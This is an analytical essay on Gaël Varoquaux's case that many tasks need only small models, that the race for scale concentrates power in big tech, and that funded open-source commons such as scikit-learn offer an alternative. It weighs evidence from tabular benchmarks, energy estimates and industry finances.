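# Gaël Varoquaux's case for small, open-source AI against concentration in big tech

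## Varoquaux, scikit-learn and the outline of his argument

Gaël Varoquaux is a French machine-learning researcher and a co-founder of scikit-learn, a free software library that analysts around the world use to make predictions from data. He works at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science. Since January 2026 he has also been chief science officer of Probabl, the company that Inria spun off to develop scikit-learn and sell services around it. In papers, talks and blog posts, mostly since 2024, he has argued that the AI industry overrates size. He says many useful tasks need only modest models, while the race to build enormous ones gives power to the few companies that can afford it. As an alternative, he proposes free tools held in common, which somebody has to pay to maintain.

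### From physics to software

Varoquaux did his doctorate in quantum physics from 2005 to 2007 under Alain Aspect, who later won a Nobel Prize, studying the use of cold atoms as sensors. Software trouble during the thesis turned him towards computing, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *Gaël Varoquaux* (2023). He began writing open-source code, worked for a time in Florence and at an American scientific-computing start-up, and returned to France in 2008 to analyse brain images with an Inria team. His home page lists him as research director at Inria and head of its Soda team, which applies machine learning to health and social questions. He has a fairly close view of the industry he criticises, having supervised Arthur Mensch, who went on to co-found Mistral AI, the French developer of large language models.

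Around 2008, Varoquaux's group was frustrated at repeatedly rewriting the same basic machine-learning tools, as he recalled on the Super Data Science Podcast's *scikit-learn's Past, Present and Future* (2023). They liked none of the existing packages, so they built scikit-learn by taking over a small add-on to SciPy, the standard collection of numerical routines for Python. They eventually replaced all of the add-on's code but kept its community of developers. Outside specialists then contributed methods the group did not know. Varoquaux says he knew nothing about random forests, now one of the library's staples, until a contributor introduced them. He wanted the library to be a machine-learning textbook "that's actually runnable".

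### What the library does

Suppose a phone company wants to know which customers are about to leave. It has a table of 10,000 past customers, one per row, with columns for the monthly bill, the type of contract and the number of calls to the help line. The last column records whether the customer left. Data arranged in rows and columns like this are called tabular data. Hospital records and company accounts are mostly tabular too.

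The analyst sets 2,000 rows aside and hands the other 8,000 to a scikit-learn command named "fit". A common method is gradient-boosted trees, which works roughly as follows (the numbers are invented). Of the 8,000 customers, 1,600 left, so the program starts by giving everybody a risk of 20%. It then searches for the yes-or-no question that best separates leavers from stayers. Suppose this is whether the customer called the help line more than three times. Of the 2,000 who did, 880 left, or 44%; of the other 6,000, 720 left, or 12%. The program moves each customer's risk part of the way towards the figure for their group, then builds another small tree of questions to reduce the remaining errors. After a hundred or so rounds, the sum of these small corrections is the model. A second command, "predict", applies it to today's customers, and the analyst uses the 2,000 rows held back to test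 how well it predicts for customers who weren't used to build it. All this takes about ten lines of code and a few seconds on a laptop.

Fitting a model is also called training, and predicting is called inference. The *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, from the French standards body AFNOR, counts the two separately in its formula for the yearly environmental impact of an AI system, *ax* + *b* + *cy*. In this formula, *a* is the impact of one inference, *x* is the number of requests in a year, *b* is the impact of training and other fixed items, *c* is the impact of one retraining, and *y* is the number of retrainings. Every term is close to zero for the phone company.

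The company could instead write out each customer's row as text, send it to a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, and ask whether this person will leave. Such a model is a foundation model, which its developer trains once on very broad data and others reuse for many tasks. Now *b* is huge. Varoquaux's *2024 highlights* (2025) put the cost of training a large language model in the hundreds of millions, a sizeable fraction of Inria's budget, although very many users share that cost. The term *a* grows too, and it applies again for every customer. Challenge Data's *Frugal AI Guide* cites an estimate of 0.42 to 1.79 watt-hours per request for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. At that rate, 10,000 customers would use between 4 and 18 kilowatt-hours, about as much as 4 to 18 washing-machine loads. This figure is loose, as the guide also arrives by another method at 160 watt-hours for a short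 answer from the older GPT-4. The compute, or processing power, is in somebody else's data centre, and the company has to send its customer records there.

The general model does have advantages. It doesn't need a table of past cases, and it can process a customer's angry emails, which a tree of yes-or-no questions cannot do unaided. By 2026, the analyst can also combine the two approaches, using the large model once, as a coding agent, to write the ten lines of scikit-learn, and the small model for all the predictions. This saves most of the compute, but the analyst still depends on a large-model vendor for writing the code.

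### How many people use it

Scikit-learn was downloaded over 2 billion times in the year to mid-2026, 93% more than in the year before, according to Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne's *Data deep dive #1*, an analysis for Probabl. Some time after 10 September 2026, Pepy's *scikit-learn* page showed 5.58 billion downloads in total and 187.6 million in the latest 30 days. In December 2023, the podcast's host quoted 1.4 million a day, or about 42 million a month.

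None of these figures is a count of users. Each download is one installation, so a cloud server that rebuilds itself every night adds one to the count each time. Estève, a scikit-learn developer at Probabl, gave the most careful analysis of the problem in a 2025 talk, *PyPI in the face*. He compared about 100 million downloads a month with 1.2 million monthly visitors to the project's website, a ratio of roughly 80 to 1. On one day in May 2025, more than half of the downloads came from machines running Amazon's version of Linux. The most downloaded release that year dated from Christmas 2021, which is hard to explain if people were choosing which version to install. Estève's best guess is automated cloud jobs, but he admits that he does not really understand what the numbers describe. On the podcast, Varoquaux guessed that scikit-learn has several million users, perhaps several dozen million.

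Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne suspect that AI coding agents are behind the recent boom. Across 40 Python data libraries, average monthly growth in downloads rose from about 2.4% in the 16 months before the first release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to over 5.4% in the 16 months after it. Week by week, scikit-learn's downloads are also somewhat correlated (0.38) with those of the AI vendors' own programming kits. They say themselves that this evidence is suggestive at best, and Estève lists causal explanations of download curves among the misleading uses of the data. It seems safe to say that many people and machines rely on scikit-learn, but nobody has shown that the number of people doubled in a year. Star History's *scikit-learn/scikit-learn* page, which counts people rather than downloads, lists about 3,500 contributors to the code by April 2026.

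### Open, common and frugal

Scikit-learn is open source, so anyone may read, use, change and share its code. If Probabl closed, the phone company could keep using its model and hire someone else to fix the library. Many AI models called "open" offer less. They have open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, but often not the training data or the code that produced them. Without the data and code, the phone company could still run such a model on its own machines, if they were big enough, but could not find out what went into it or rebuild it.

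A digital commons is a digital resource that anyone may use and that a community maintains and governs. An open-source licence alone does not create one, because a company can publish code under such a licence and still make every decision about it. Varoquaux's account of scikit-learn is largely about who reviews the changes, who writes the documentation, and how a newcomer earns trust.

"Frugal AI" has an official French definition, of a sort. More than a hundred people drew up the AFNOR document in the first half of 2024, at the initiative of Ecolab, an innovation unit of the environment ministry. It carries a notice that nobody should present it as a French standard. It defines efficiency as getting a given result with the least means. Frugality is the ability to make do with a result that is good enough, after rethinking what one needs. The official English summary, Ecolab's *General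 framework for frugal AI* (2024), sets three conditions for a frugal service:

- Somebody has demonstrated that the task needs AI at all, rather than a less energy-hungry solution.
- The producer, the provider and the client follow good practices to reduce the environmental impact.
- They have examined the uses beforehand, and aim to keep them within planetary boundaries, the limits of what the Earth's systems can bear.

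The phone company would be efficient if it compressed its language model until each prediction used half the electricity. To be frugal, it would first have to ask whether it could simply call everyone who has phoned the help line more than three times. If halving the electricity per prediction tempts the company to score its customers every day instead of every month, its total consumption rises about fifteenfold.

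Varoquaux does use the word "frugality", in an invited talk titled *Frugality is social, and its absence is a problem*. Its abstract opens with the distinction between efficiency and frugality: algorithms and hardware keep getting more efficient, yet AI keeps needing more power. But in *2025 highlights* (2026), he describes his own research aim as "resource efficient progress", and AFNOR's vocabulary treats efficiency as the weaker idea. He also means something broader by frugality than AFNOR does. AFNOR's document covers only the environment, not social or ethical questions, whereas Varoquaux is mainly concerned with the social question.

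### The argument and its dates

Varoquaux has made his case in separate works, the main ones within sixteen months. In September 2024 he released *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* with Sasha Luccioni, an AI and climate researcher, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. The paper appeared in 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. On 21 January 2025 he gave a talk in Paris, *AI: from tech to public policy*, on AI's risks, including the concentration of power.

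On 1 March 2025 he posted *Science must drive the narratives that shape society*, a short extract from his speech on receiving an honorary doctorate from UC Louvain in Belgium. It discusses the role of academics and mentions neither model size nor any company. He says that academics create and share knowledge, and that in computer science this calls for open technology, because others can study it and pass it on. Because the public trusts academics, he argues, they are also partly responsible for the stories people tell about technology. He says their job with AI, which people now call a new industrial revolution, is to give a sober assessment "without false promises and blind spots".

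This explains why a software developer spends so much effort on wording. By his own summary, part of the 2024 paper examines the language of landmark AI publications and company announcements to show how growth in size became the accepted sign of success. He concludes from it that fellow academics should do research that does not depend on scale, avoid demanding more compute when they review papers, and always publish how much compute a result took.

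On 10 October 2025, Varoquaux posted his speech on receiving France's National Order of Merit, in which he called the triumph of open source bitter and said that it needs economic ambition. On 14 January 2026, he announced his new post at Probabl in *Stepping up as probabl's CSO to supercharge scikit-learn and its ecosystem* (2026). Until then he had been a co-founder and adviser, with a tenth of his Inria time set aside for the company as of early 2025. He asks for sober assessments, but he now helps run a company that gains if customers conclude that smaller tools are enough. A slide in his January 2025 talk uses Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. He aimed the remark at AI's enthusiasts, but it also applies to him and is a reason to check his claims against other people's evidence.

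Put together, the argument has three steps:

1. Many useful tasks do not need very large models.
2. The pursuit of scale concentrates power in the companies that can pay for it.
3. Open tools held in common are an alternative, but only if somebody pays for their upkeep.

The first step in his argument is that "we don't always need very complex models", as he said on the podcast. He added that they may do harm because they are harder to audit, a task that European banks and insurers among scikit-learn's sponsors had asked for help with. In the same conversation, he said he had become more convinced over the years that complex models are right for certain applications. One impressive large model therefore does not refute him, but his argument would be weakened by evidence that large general models now do better on the ordinary tasks he has in mind, at a price ordinary users can pay.

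The second step does not depend on the first. Even if every task needed a giant model, it would still matter that one company makes the chips and most of the world rents them from "big landlords", as he wrote in *2024 highlights*. The third step needs both of the others, and it looks like the weakest part of the argument because the first two are largely about different things. His best examples of tasks that don't need scale use tables of data, while the concentration he objects to comes mostly from language models. A hospital that forecasts readmissions with scikit-learn saves money and keeps its records in-house, but it takes almost no business from the companies that sell language models.

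## What smaller models can do, and where scale wins

Most of the evidence that useful tasks don't need very large models comes from Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker's 2024 paper, *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*. They dispute the assumptions that performance improves because models grow and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They grant that scale helps in some cases, but complain of "too much focus on scale and not enough value on other research". This claim is hard to test because they never say how much focus on scale would be right.

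### Performance against size

Varoquaux and his co-authors estimate that the largest models grew 4.8-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, while the price of memory hardly changed. To see how much this growth improved performance, they plotted performance against scale on six public benchmarks. Performance tends to level off as models grow, but the size at which this happens varies widely between benchmarks.

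| Task | Measure of scale | What Varoquaux and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining organs in medical scans | Memory used | About 1 GB performs well |
| Finding objects in photographs | Model size | 0.7 GB performs well |
| Labelling every part of a scene | Model size | May take up to 3 GB |
| Predicting from tables | Training time | Trees beat neural networks and train faster |
| Turning text into numbers that capture its meaning | Model size | 1.3 GB does a good job |
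| Language-understanding tests | Model size | May take more than 20 GB |

The data are mostly leaderboard entries from different teams, not models trained with the same recipe at several sizes. A flat curve may mean that size has stopped helping, that top scores are already near the test's maximum, or that few teams have worked hard on the large models. The plots are therefore good evidence that a buyer can often get close to the best score with a modest model, but they reveal little about how well a better-trained large model could do.

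In 2023, Eriksson and colleagues compared methods for predicting how patients would fare after epilepsy surgery. They found no difference between deep learning, boosted trees and logistic regression, an old method that adds up weighted risk factors. Rajkomar and colleagues reported in 2018 on deep learning for hospital records, but their appendices show that logistic regression did equally well. In a 2021 benchmark on intensive-care data, Yèche and colleagues found that deep learning performed worse than other methods. Varoquaux and colleagues also cite a robot that serves dishes using a vision network of only 22 MB, and the travel site Booking.com, which found that beyond some point better models stopped adding value.

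These cases are hand-picked, so they show that such tasks exist but not that they are typical. They also favour small models, since medical studies often have few patients and a large model can easily memorise the data. None of the health examples involves reading a doctor's letter or answering a patient's question.

### Energy and the rebound effect

On energy, the paper reuses measurements that Luccioni made with other colleagues. Energy per query ranges from a thousandth of a watt-hour to ten watt-hours, across tasks from classifying text to generating images. Part of that range comes from the tasks, since generating an image takes more computation than classifying a review as good or bad. But Varoquaux and colleagues also report that general-purpose models use more energy than models trained for a specific task. They worry most about web search, where companies are replacing older systems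 that use less energy with generative ones. They estimate that after a few weeks of commercial use, ChatGPT had used more energy answering queries than it had in training.

Varoquaux and his co-authors argue that better hardware and algorithms won't solve this because of the rebound effect, which the economist William Stanley Jevons described for coal in 1865. When a technology becomes more efficient, it gets cheaper and people use more of it, like the phone company that starts scoring its customers every day. In AI, they cite AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that matched tens of thousands of ordinary processors with a few graphics chips (GPUs). This could have opened the field to everybody, but researchers bought more GPUs instead, and training a recent language model takes millions of GPU-hours.

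The rebound argument seems right as a warning against relying on efficiency alone, but it applies to small models too. If Varoquaux's team makes predictions from tables ten times cheaper, companies may make far more than ten times as many. The extra use isn't a loss if people get something worthwhile from it. The paper gives historical examples but doesn't measure how large the rebound is in AI.

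### A frontier instead of a record

The paper proposes that researchers define the state of the art as a frontier between performance and compute, rather than as a single top score. Suppose four models predict which customers will leave a phone company (the numbers are invented). Model A is right 80% of the time and needs one second of computing. B reaches 82% in ten seconds, C 81% in a minute, and D 85% in an hour. C is off the frontier because B is more accurate and faster. A, B and D are on it because no other model is both more accurate and faster than any of them.

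A new model that reaches 87% in ten hours extends the frontier at the high-resource end. The paper calls this resource-intensive progress, the kind that usually makes headlines. A model that reaches 85% in one minute is resource-efficient progress and pushes D off the frontier. The paper argues that the field should celebrate this too, compare every large system with a simple one, and report measures such as samples processed per kilowatt-hour.

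*Green AI* (2019) had already called on researchers to value efficiency, while acknowledging that more resources still improved results, with diminishing returns. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes from the 2024 paper that scaling should be neither the default nor something to oppose everywhere. That is a fair reading, because D and A are both on the frontier. The choice between them depends on how much five more correct predictions in a hundred are worth to the phone company.

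### Why trees used to win on tables

The table benchmark in the 2024 paper comes from *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022). The researchers compared three tree-based methods with four neural networks on 45 datasets, with training data cut to at most 10,000 rows. Because results depend heavily on a model's settings, they tried around 400 random combinations per dataset, which took 20,000 hours of computing. The tree-based methods performed better however many combinations were tried, and they usually ran faster.

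They then altered the data to find out why. When they smoothed out abrupt jumps in the outcomes used for training, the trees got markedly worse but the neural networks barely changed, which suggests that the networks had not been learning the jumps in the first place. They also tested the effect of useless columns. Boosted trees did almost as well with half the columns deleted, and adding junk columns hurt simple neural networks more than trees. Finally, they rotated the data, replacing columns such as age and weight with blends of the two, and the neural networks then outperformed the trees. A tree splits the data on one column at a time, so it benefits when each column means something by itself.

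Grinsztajn and colleagues tidied the datasets by removing missing values and any category column with more than 20 different entries. They did not study very small or very large tables.

### Foundation models for tables

The result held for about two and a half years, until TabPFNv2 came out in January 2025 and beat tuned trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. It is the second version of TabPFN, a foundation model for tables that the company Prior Labs now develops. Its makers train it once, on millions of artificial tables, each generated from random cause-and-effect rules. To use it, the phone company supplies its records of past customers together with those of new ones, and the model fills in the missing last column in one pass, without adjusting its parameters to the company's data.

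It was expensive on larger tables, and Varoquaux's team built TabICL to fix that. Both models rely on attention, a mechanism that compares items with each other. For a table with *n* rows and *p* columns, Varoquaux, in *TabICL pretraining the best tabular learner*, puts the cost of TabPFNv2 on the order of *np*² + *pn*². The first term comes from comparing columns within each row, and the second from comparing rows within each column. With 10,000 rows and 100 columns:

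- *np*² = 10,000 × 100² = 100 million units
- *pn*² = 100 × 10,000² = 10 billion units

The second term therefore accounts for about 99% of the computation. TabICL first compresses each row into a fixed-length summary and then compares only the summaries, so it needs on the order of *np*² + *n*² operations. That is 100 million plus 100 million, or about a fiftieth of TabPFNv2's total.

The gain in running time is much smaller. In *TabICL*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) measured roughly 20 seconds for their model on a table of this size, against 100 seconds for TabPFNv2. Their appendix predicts both models' running times with *np*(*n* + *p*), which multiplies out to the TabPFNv2 formula. On this account, the models differ only by a constant factor, which Qu and colleagues put at about five for large tables. The appendix formula doesn't really conflict with Varoquaux's. It is a rough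 fit to running times on tables below 30,000 rows, while his describes how the work grows and leaves out how long each unit takes. For instance, TabICL's row summaries are bulky, so each comparison between them takes longer. For both models, the work still grows with the square of the number of rows.

TabICL beat both TabPFNv2 and CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, on 56 datasets with over 10,000 rows. Its successor has about 28 million parameters. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) report in *TabICLv2* that this newer model beats heavily tuned trees without any tuning.

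The March 2025 revision of the 2024 paper still states that trees predict better than neural networks on business tables, although Varoquaux's own team had published evidence to the contrary a month earlier. This does little to weaken the broader argument, because the neural networks that outperform trees are also small. TabICLv2 takes up 56 MB at two bytes per parameter.

### Another race for scale?

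Small models for tables may not stay small. In January 2026, Varoquaux wrote that he feared work on tables was "leading us into a race for scale again". Model sizes since then partly support his concern. TabPFNv2 had 7 to 11 million parameters. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published in September, describes a model with 220 million and acknowledges that the most accurate table models have become larger, slower and harder to deploy.

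Still, efficiency has improved along with size. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 adopted TabICL's approach of compressing rows first, and lists TabPFN-3's limit as a million rows. Prior Labs also offers a fast version of TabPFN-3.5 with 84 million parameters, which runs up to six times faster with a small loss of accuracy. Some of the size may not be needed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 and a variant with half its depth scored nearly the same on eight medical datasets. Even a model with 220 million parameters is about 3,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from 2024.

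Whether the new models have beaten trees depends on the table. By May 2026, *TabPFN-3* (2026), also from Prior Labs, could state that they had displaced boosted trees on standard small and medium benchmarks. Other comparisons are less one-sided:

- Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, ran untuned models on 3,030 datasets and found no dominant winner. They used an older TabPFN, and only on the 1,815 datasets small enough for it.
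- *Beyond IID* (2026) covers 142 datasets chosen to resemble real applications. Foundation models matched or beat the rest on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Trees and conventional neural networks stayed ahead on larger tables, and on grouped ones, where the model must predict for, say, a hospital it has never seen. Two of the three foundation models did not run on the largest tables, and the benchmark gave them a basic random forest's score instead.
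- On two intensive-care databases, *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* has XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, ahead of TabPFN-3 by 0.819 to 0.792 and by 0.792 to 0.759.

TabPFN-3.5 is newer than the models in these comparisons. Prior Labs finds that it matches the best rivals on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, using a slightly different test procedure, but that tuned neural networks still lead on very large ones. For the phone company's 8,000 training rows, a foundation model would probably predict somewhat better than trees. But the trees would need no GPU, and the company could more easily explain their predictions to a regulator.

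### The progress of general models

The paper has aged worst on language models. Its plot of them uses a 2023 leaderboard, and it describes the field as chasing an "illusory, and unattainable goal of general intelligence".

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That same month, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its library, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859.

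The forecast that general intelligence is "unattainable" now looks like a bad one, although the concept can still be called ill-defined and a model that falls short on nearly six projects in ten is not yet a general worker. The flat curve for language models reflected the models and tests of 2023 rather than a limit. The paper also objected that benchmarks represent real use poorly and that models exploit shortcuts in them. That objection is much weaker here, because the index consists of paid work and a proof checker doesn't accept shortcuts.

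The claim that not every task needs a large model still holds. Proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't help anyone forecast hospital readmissions. There is also some direct evidence from tabular data. Qu and colleagues, who made TabICLv2, found that with only 16 training rows it predicted better than Claude Opus 4.6, a general model from early 2026. Newer general models might do better, and a general model can also write a few lines of code that call TabICL instead of making the predictions itself. The points about energy and rebound also hold, and more capable models probably make the rebound larger, since people have more reasons to use them.

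The complaint about "too much focus" on large models is harder to assess. It was easier to make when scale's main product was a chatbot with unreliable answers. The case for more research on small models is as good as before, but the argument for less research on large ones has weakened.

These results don't establish how much of the progress is due to scale, because they compare finished products that may differ in size, training data, training methods and the time they spend on each problem. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with the same recipe. "Scale" also has several meanings. The paper's plots mostly show how much memory a model takes up, so they would miss gains from letting the same model work for longer.

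Qu and colleagues changed the ingredients of TabICLv2, a model for tabular data, one at a time. The new generator of artificial tables mattered most. Three other changes, including a better training algorithm, each gave the model about a 64% chance of beating the version without that change. None of these changes required a bigger model. We can't assume the same proportions for language models, but the experiment shows that comparing models by size can miss much of what improves them.

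### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the classic case for scale in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and this helps at first. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it eventually overtake the hand-built ones. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, not on imitating grandmasters. Sutton's argument is about the long run, so listing tasks where small models are good enough today does not refute it.

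Varoquaux and colleagues call Sutton's lesson partly incorrect. Sutton attributes progress to the falling price of computing, but they point out that the amount of compute AI uses has grown much faster than the price has fallen, so progress also came from spending more. In 2013, a notable model could be trained in a day on a games console. By 2020, the largest training runs needed more than a day on the biggest supercomputer.

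They are right about the spending, but this corrects only Sutton's explanation, because general methods with more compute still won, whoever paid. The spending does affect who can take part. If computing only got cheaper, every laboratory would eventually benefit, whereas competing on budgets favours the companies with the most money.

TabICL itself supports Sutton's argument. In 2022, Varoquaux and his co-authors attributed the success of tree-based models to the assumptions built into them. Three years later, TabICL's general architecture had learned similar tendencies from examples, and Varoquaux notes that it divides up the data along the columns much as a tree does. Human insight still played a part, because Qu and colleagues generated 30% of the artificial tables with tree-based models specifically to pass on those tendencies. The pretraining took two weeks on three GPUs, which a public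 research team can afford.

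## How scale concentrates power, and what open source can change

A public research team can afford to train TabICL, but not a leading language model. Varoquaux and colleagues argue that this gap is self-reinforcing. Costly chips and training runs favour companies that already have money, data centres and customers. Those companies then have a reason to keep promoting the kind of AI that only they can build.

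### Who pays whom

When the 2024 paper came out, training a large model could cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and one H100, then Nvidia's most powerful chip, cost up to $40,000. Chips were also scarce, and the large cloud companies had privileged access to them. Even well-funded start-ups such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral therefore rented computing power from a few firms.

Those firms also invest in the start-ups that rent their machines. Three cloud companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, while start-ups spent up to 80 or 90% of their early funding on cloud computing. In an invented example, a start-up raises $90 million, including $60 million from a cloud company, and spends $75 million renting that company's machines. The cloud company receives more than it invested and keeps its shares. It has to pay to supply the computing,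 but much of its new revenue is money it invested, and the start-up now depends on its machines.

Yann Lechelle, Probabl's chief executive, used to run Scaleway, a French competitor of the American clouds. He told French deputies in March 2026 that the big clouds attract start-ups with low, sometimes negative, prices and then make it exorbitantly expensive to leave (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2026).

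The cloud companies also control much of the access to customers, because they can add a model to contracts that businesses have already signed. A supplier of models can also compete with its own customers. Jasper sold a writing assistant built on a GPT model licensed from OpenAI, which then released ChatGPT and offered much the same service. Varoquaux and his co-authors compare this to complaints that Amazon used data about sellers on its marketplace to design rival products. They worry that a model supplier could use its customers' data in the same way, but they don't show that anyone used Jasper's.

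The effect on research is less clear. The paper quotes a reviewer who wondered whether a larger model would eliminate the problem a study examined, and asked the researchers to demonstrate it. Few university labs can afford to do that without help from industry. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which Besiroglu and colleagues found that the growing gap in compute coincided with fewer purely academic teams working on foundation models. Higher salaries in industry could explain some of that decline. Where training is cheap, as it is for models of tabular data, a public team can still publish a leading model.

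The paper's best example of why it matters who holds this power is OpenAI, which softened its ban on military uses in 2024 and later partnered with Anduril, a weapons company. Even someone who approves of the decision can find it odd that so few people made it.

### Do the costs add up?

Varoquaux and colleagues also claim that the costs of scale-first AI "don't add up". They cite estimates that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run in 2023 and that OpenAI would lose $5 billion in 2024.

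Spending on equipment is larger still. The paper cites an estimate that Meta spent $18 billion on GPUs in 2024, and a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest over $100 billion in AI infrastructure. This spending is income for the companies that sell the chips and rent out the machines.

The paper mainly blames the cost of answering users' queries. It cites Alphabet's chairman, who said that a search with Google's chatbot Bard cost ten times as much as an ordinary one. But running ChatGPT at $700,000 a day comes to about $256 million a year, a twentieth of OpenAI's estimated loss in 2024. This comparison is rough because the two figures are for different years, and ChatGPT probably cost more to run in 2024.

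OpenAI's loss therefore supports the claim better than it supports the reason behind it. A loss also reflects spending on researchers' pay and on training future models, which a company can cut if it has to. The paper cites gross margins of 50 to 60% in generative AI, which are low for software but mean customers pay at least twice what it costs to serve them. A large loss in one year also doesn't show that the business can never be profitable, since a young company may spend heavily before its revenue grows.

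The two complaints partly conflict. If large models never pay for themselves, the companies that spent most on them will lose most, which might undo some of the concentration. In his January 2025 slides, Varoquaux says there is an AI bubble. But a crash would probably hurt the start-ups first, and the big cloud companies, which have other businesses, could buy up what was left. Meanwhile, the losses keep competitors out, since very few companies can find investors willing to cover billions of dollars a year.

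### Concentration among the other risks

In the same slides, Varoquaux sorts the risks of AI into three groups: those from imperfect systems, those from malicious use, and systemic ones. Concentration of power comes first in the systemic group. "Critical emergent behavior", which presumably means dangerous behaviour that nobody designed, comes last, after jobs, cultural diversity, and the electricity and carbon footprint. The order may mean little, but he gives misinformation, privacy, bias, energy and concentration at least a slide each, and emergent behaviour none.

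The 2024 paper gives a low ranking to some risks that it describes as speculative for the systems of the day but worth considering if AI becomes much more powerful. AI has since become much more powerful, so this ranking needs to be reconsidered. Many AI safety researchers would put emergent behaviour at or near the top. Their priorities can also conflict with Varoquaux's opposition to concentration, because a government can supervise five developers more easily than five thousand.

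Varoquaux says that concentration makes misinformation, privacy loss and bias worse. The slides give only fragments of the reasoning, such as "Automation centralizes choices", but the rest is fairly easy to infer. A central service collects everyone's data in one place. If a single model screens benefit claims for a whole country, its bias affects every claimant, whereas ten different systems would at least make different mistakes. Similarly, if millions of people rely on a single chatbot for news, its errors can reach all of them.

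Varoquaux's example of bias, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, only partly fits the argument that scale concentrates power. The Dutch tax authority, using a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Power was concentrated in a government office, but the case didn't involve large models or big tech, and a small open-source model used in the same office could have done the same damage.

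### The French AI commission and open washing

Much of the talk came from Varoquaux's work on the French AI commission, which reported in 2024. Its 15 members were eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society, and included his former student Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. Varoquaux (2024) summarised the commission's conclusions for an audience in Shanghai that July, in *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance*. The commission called for openness and AI commons to achieve "collective appropriation" of AI, meaning roughly that society as a whole should adopt it and have a say in it.

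It also proposed a World AI Organization that would include states, researchers, companies and public-interest groups. This body would set standards, including for audits, and report on the state of knowledge about AI. Two years later, at the same Shanghai conference, China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding states. Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes the new organisation in *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026). It is based in Shanghai and will help developing countries build AI capacity, so it looks more like a tool of Chinese diplomacy than the shared governance the commission had in mind.

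Varoquaux names several obstacles to openness. Legal liability can end open-source projects, since a volunteer can't pay damages. Developers often don't disclose which data they used. And some companies practise "open washing", advertising a model as open when users get only the weights, or a licence that forbids commercial use.

Open washing can save a company work as well as improve its image. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets others use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Baker therefore wants an EU body to check that systems claiming the exemption meet published criteria.

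But people still disagree about what makes a model truly open. Some say its developer must release all the training data. Others reply that copyright and privacy law make this impractical, and that very few models would qualify. Baker suggests making the Open Source Initiative's definition, which critics consider too weak, the minimum for public funding, and giving more money and compute to projects that disclose more. This seems sensible because it rewards openness without waiting for the dispute to end.

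### Who sets the agenda

In a part of the January 2025 talk marked as personal thoughts, Varoquaux writes under a chart of rising training costs that "open source no longer enables setting the agenda". Scikit-learn's developers helped set an agenda by choosing which methods to include in a library that analysts around the world used. Writing that code took skill and time but little equipment. With large language models, whoever pays for the training run decides what to build, and everybody else can adapt the result only if the owner releases it.

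This limits his remedy a good deal. If he is right, publishing more open code won't change which large models companies build. Open source can still let users leave a supplier, let outsiders look for faults, and provide good tools where training is cheap. Outsiders may also have some influence through released models, but they depend on companies to release them. Baker recalls that after Meta's Llama became widely available in 2023, individuals without big budgets got it running on smaller and smaller devices.

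Varoquaux is also pessimistic about regulation, the obvious alternative. He says rules could level the playing field but fail because countries compete with each other. He still ends his slides with a call for openness, which is a bit surprising after such a diagnosis. Open projects would need enough funding to choose their own direction, and he doesn't say who would provide it.

### Three versions of digital sovereignty

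Open source is popular with French politicians partly because it promises digital sovereignty, but people in this debate mean different things by the term.

Varoquaux sees technological sovereignty mostly as the user's independence. The 2024 paper mentions sovereignty only once, warning that the concentration of AI resources, mainly in the United States, threatens it "globally". The paper proposes models that people can run on widely available hardware at moderate cost, which would help a hospital in Nairobi as much as one in Lyon.

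Lechelle, speaking to the Assemblée nationale for Eurostack, an association of European technology suppliers, called sovereignty a fundamentally economic subject. He cited a study by the consultancy Asteres, which found that €260 billion a year leaves Europe for foreign digital suppliers. OVH, one of Europe's largest cloud companies, has revenue of about €1 billion. Lechelle said local suppliers would double or triple their revenue if buyers redirected 1 to 3% of the outflow to them. One per cent is €2.6 billion, so this is plausible if a few suppliers of OVH's size share the money.

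Varoquaux wants public tenders to require open-source foundations, so that buyers can change supplier. He also called openness a catch-up tactic that every challenger uses. This is probably true, but it should worry anyone who wants a lasting commons, because a challenger that catches up no longer needs to be open. He distinguished digital commons such as Wikipedia from commercial products built on open source, and his own interest is in the products. He criticised the French state's digital directorate for writing software instead of buying it from companies that, like his own, maintain open source.

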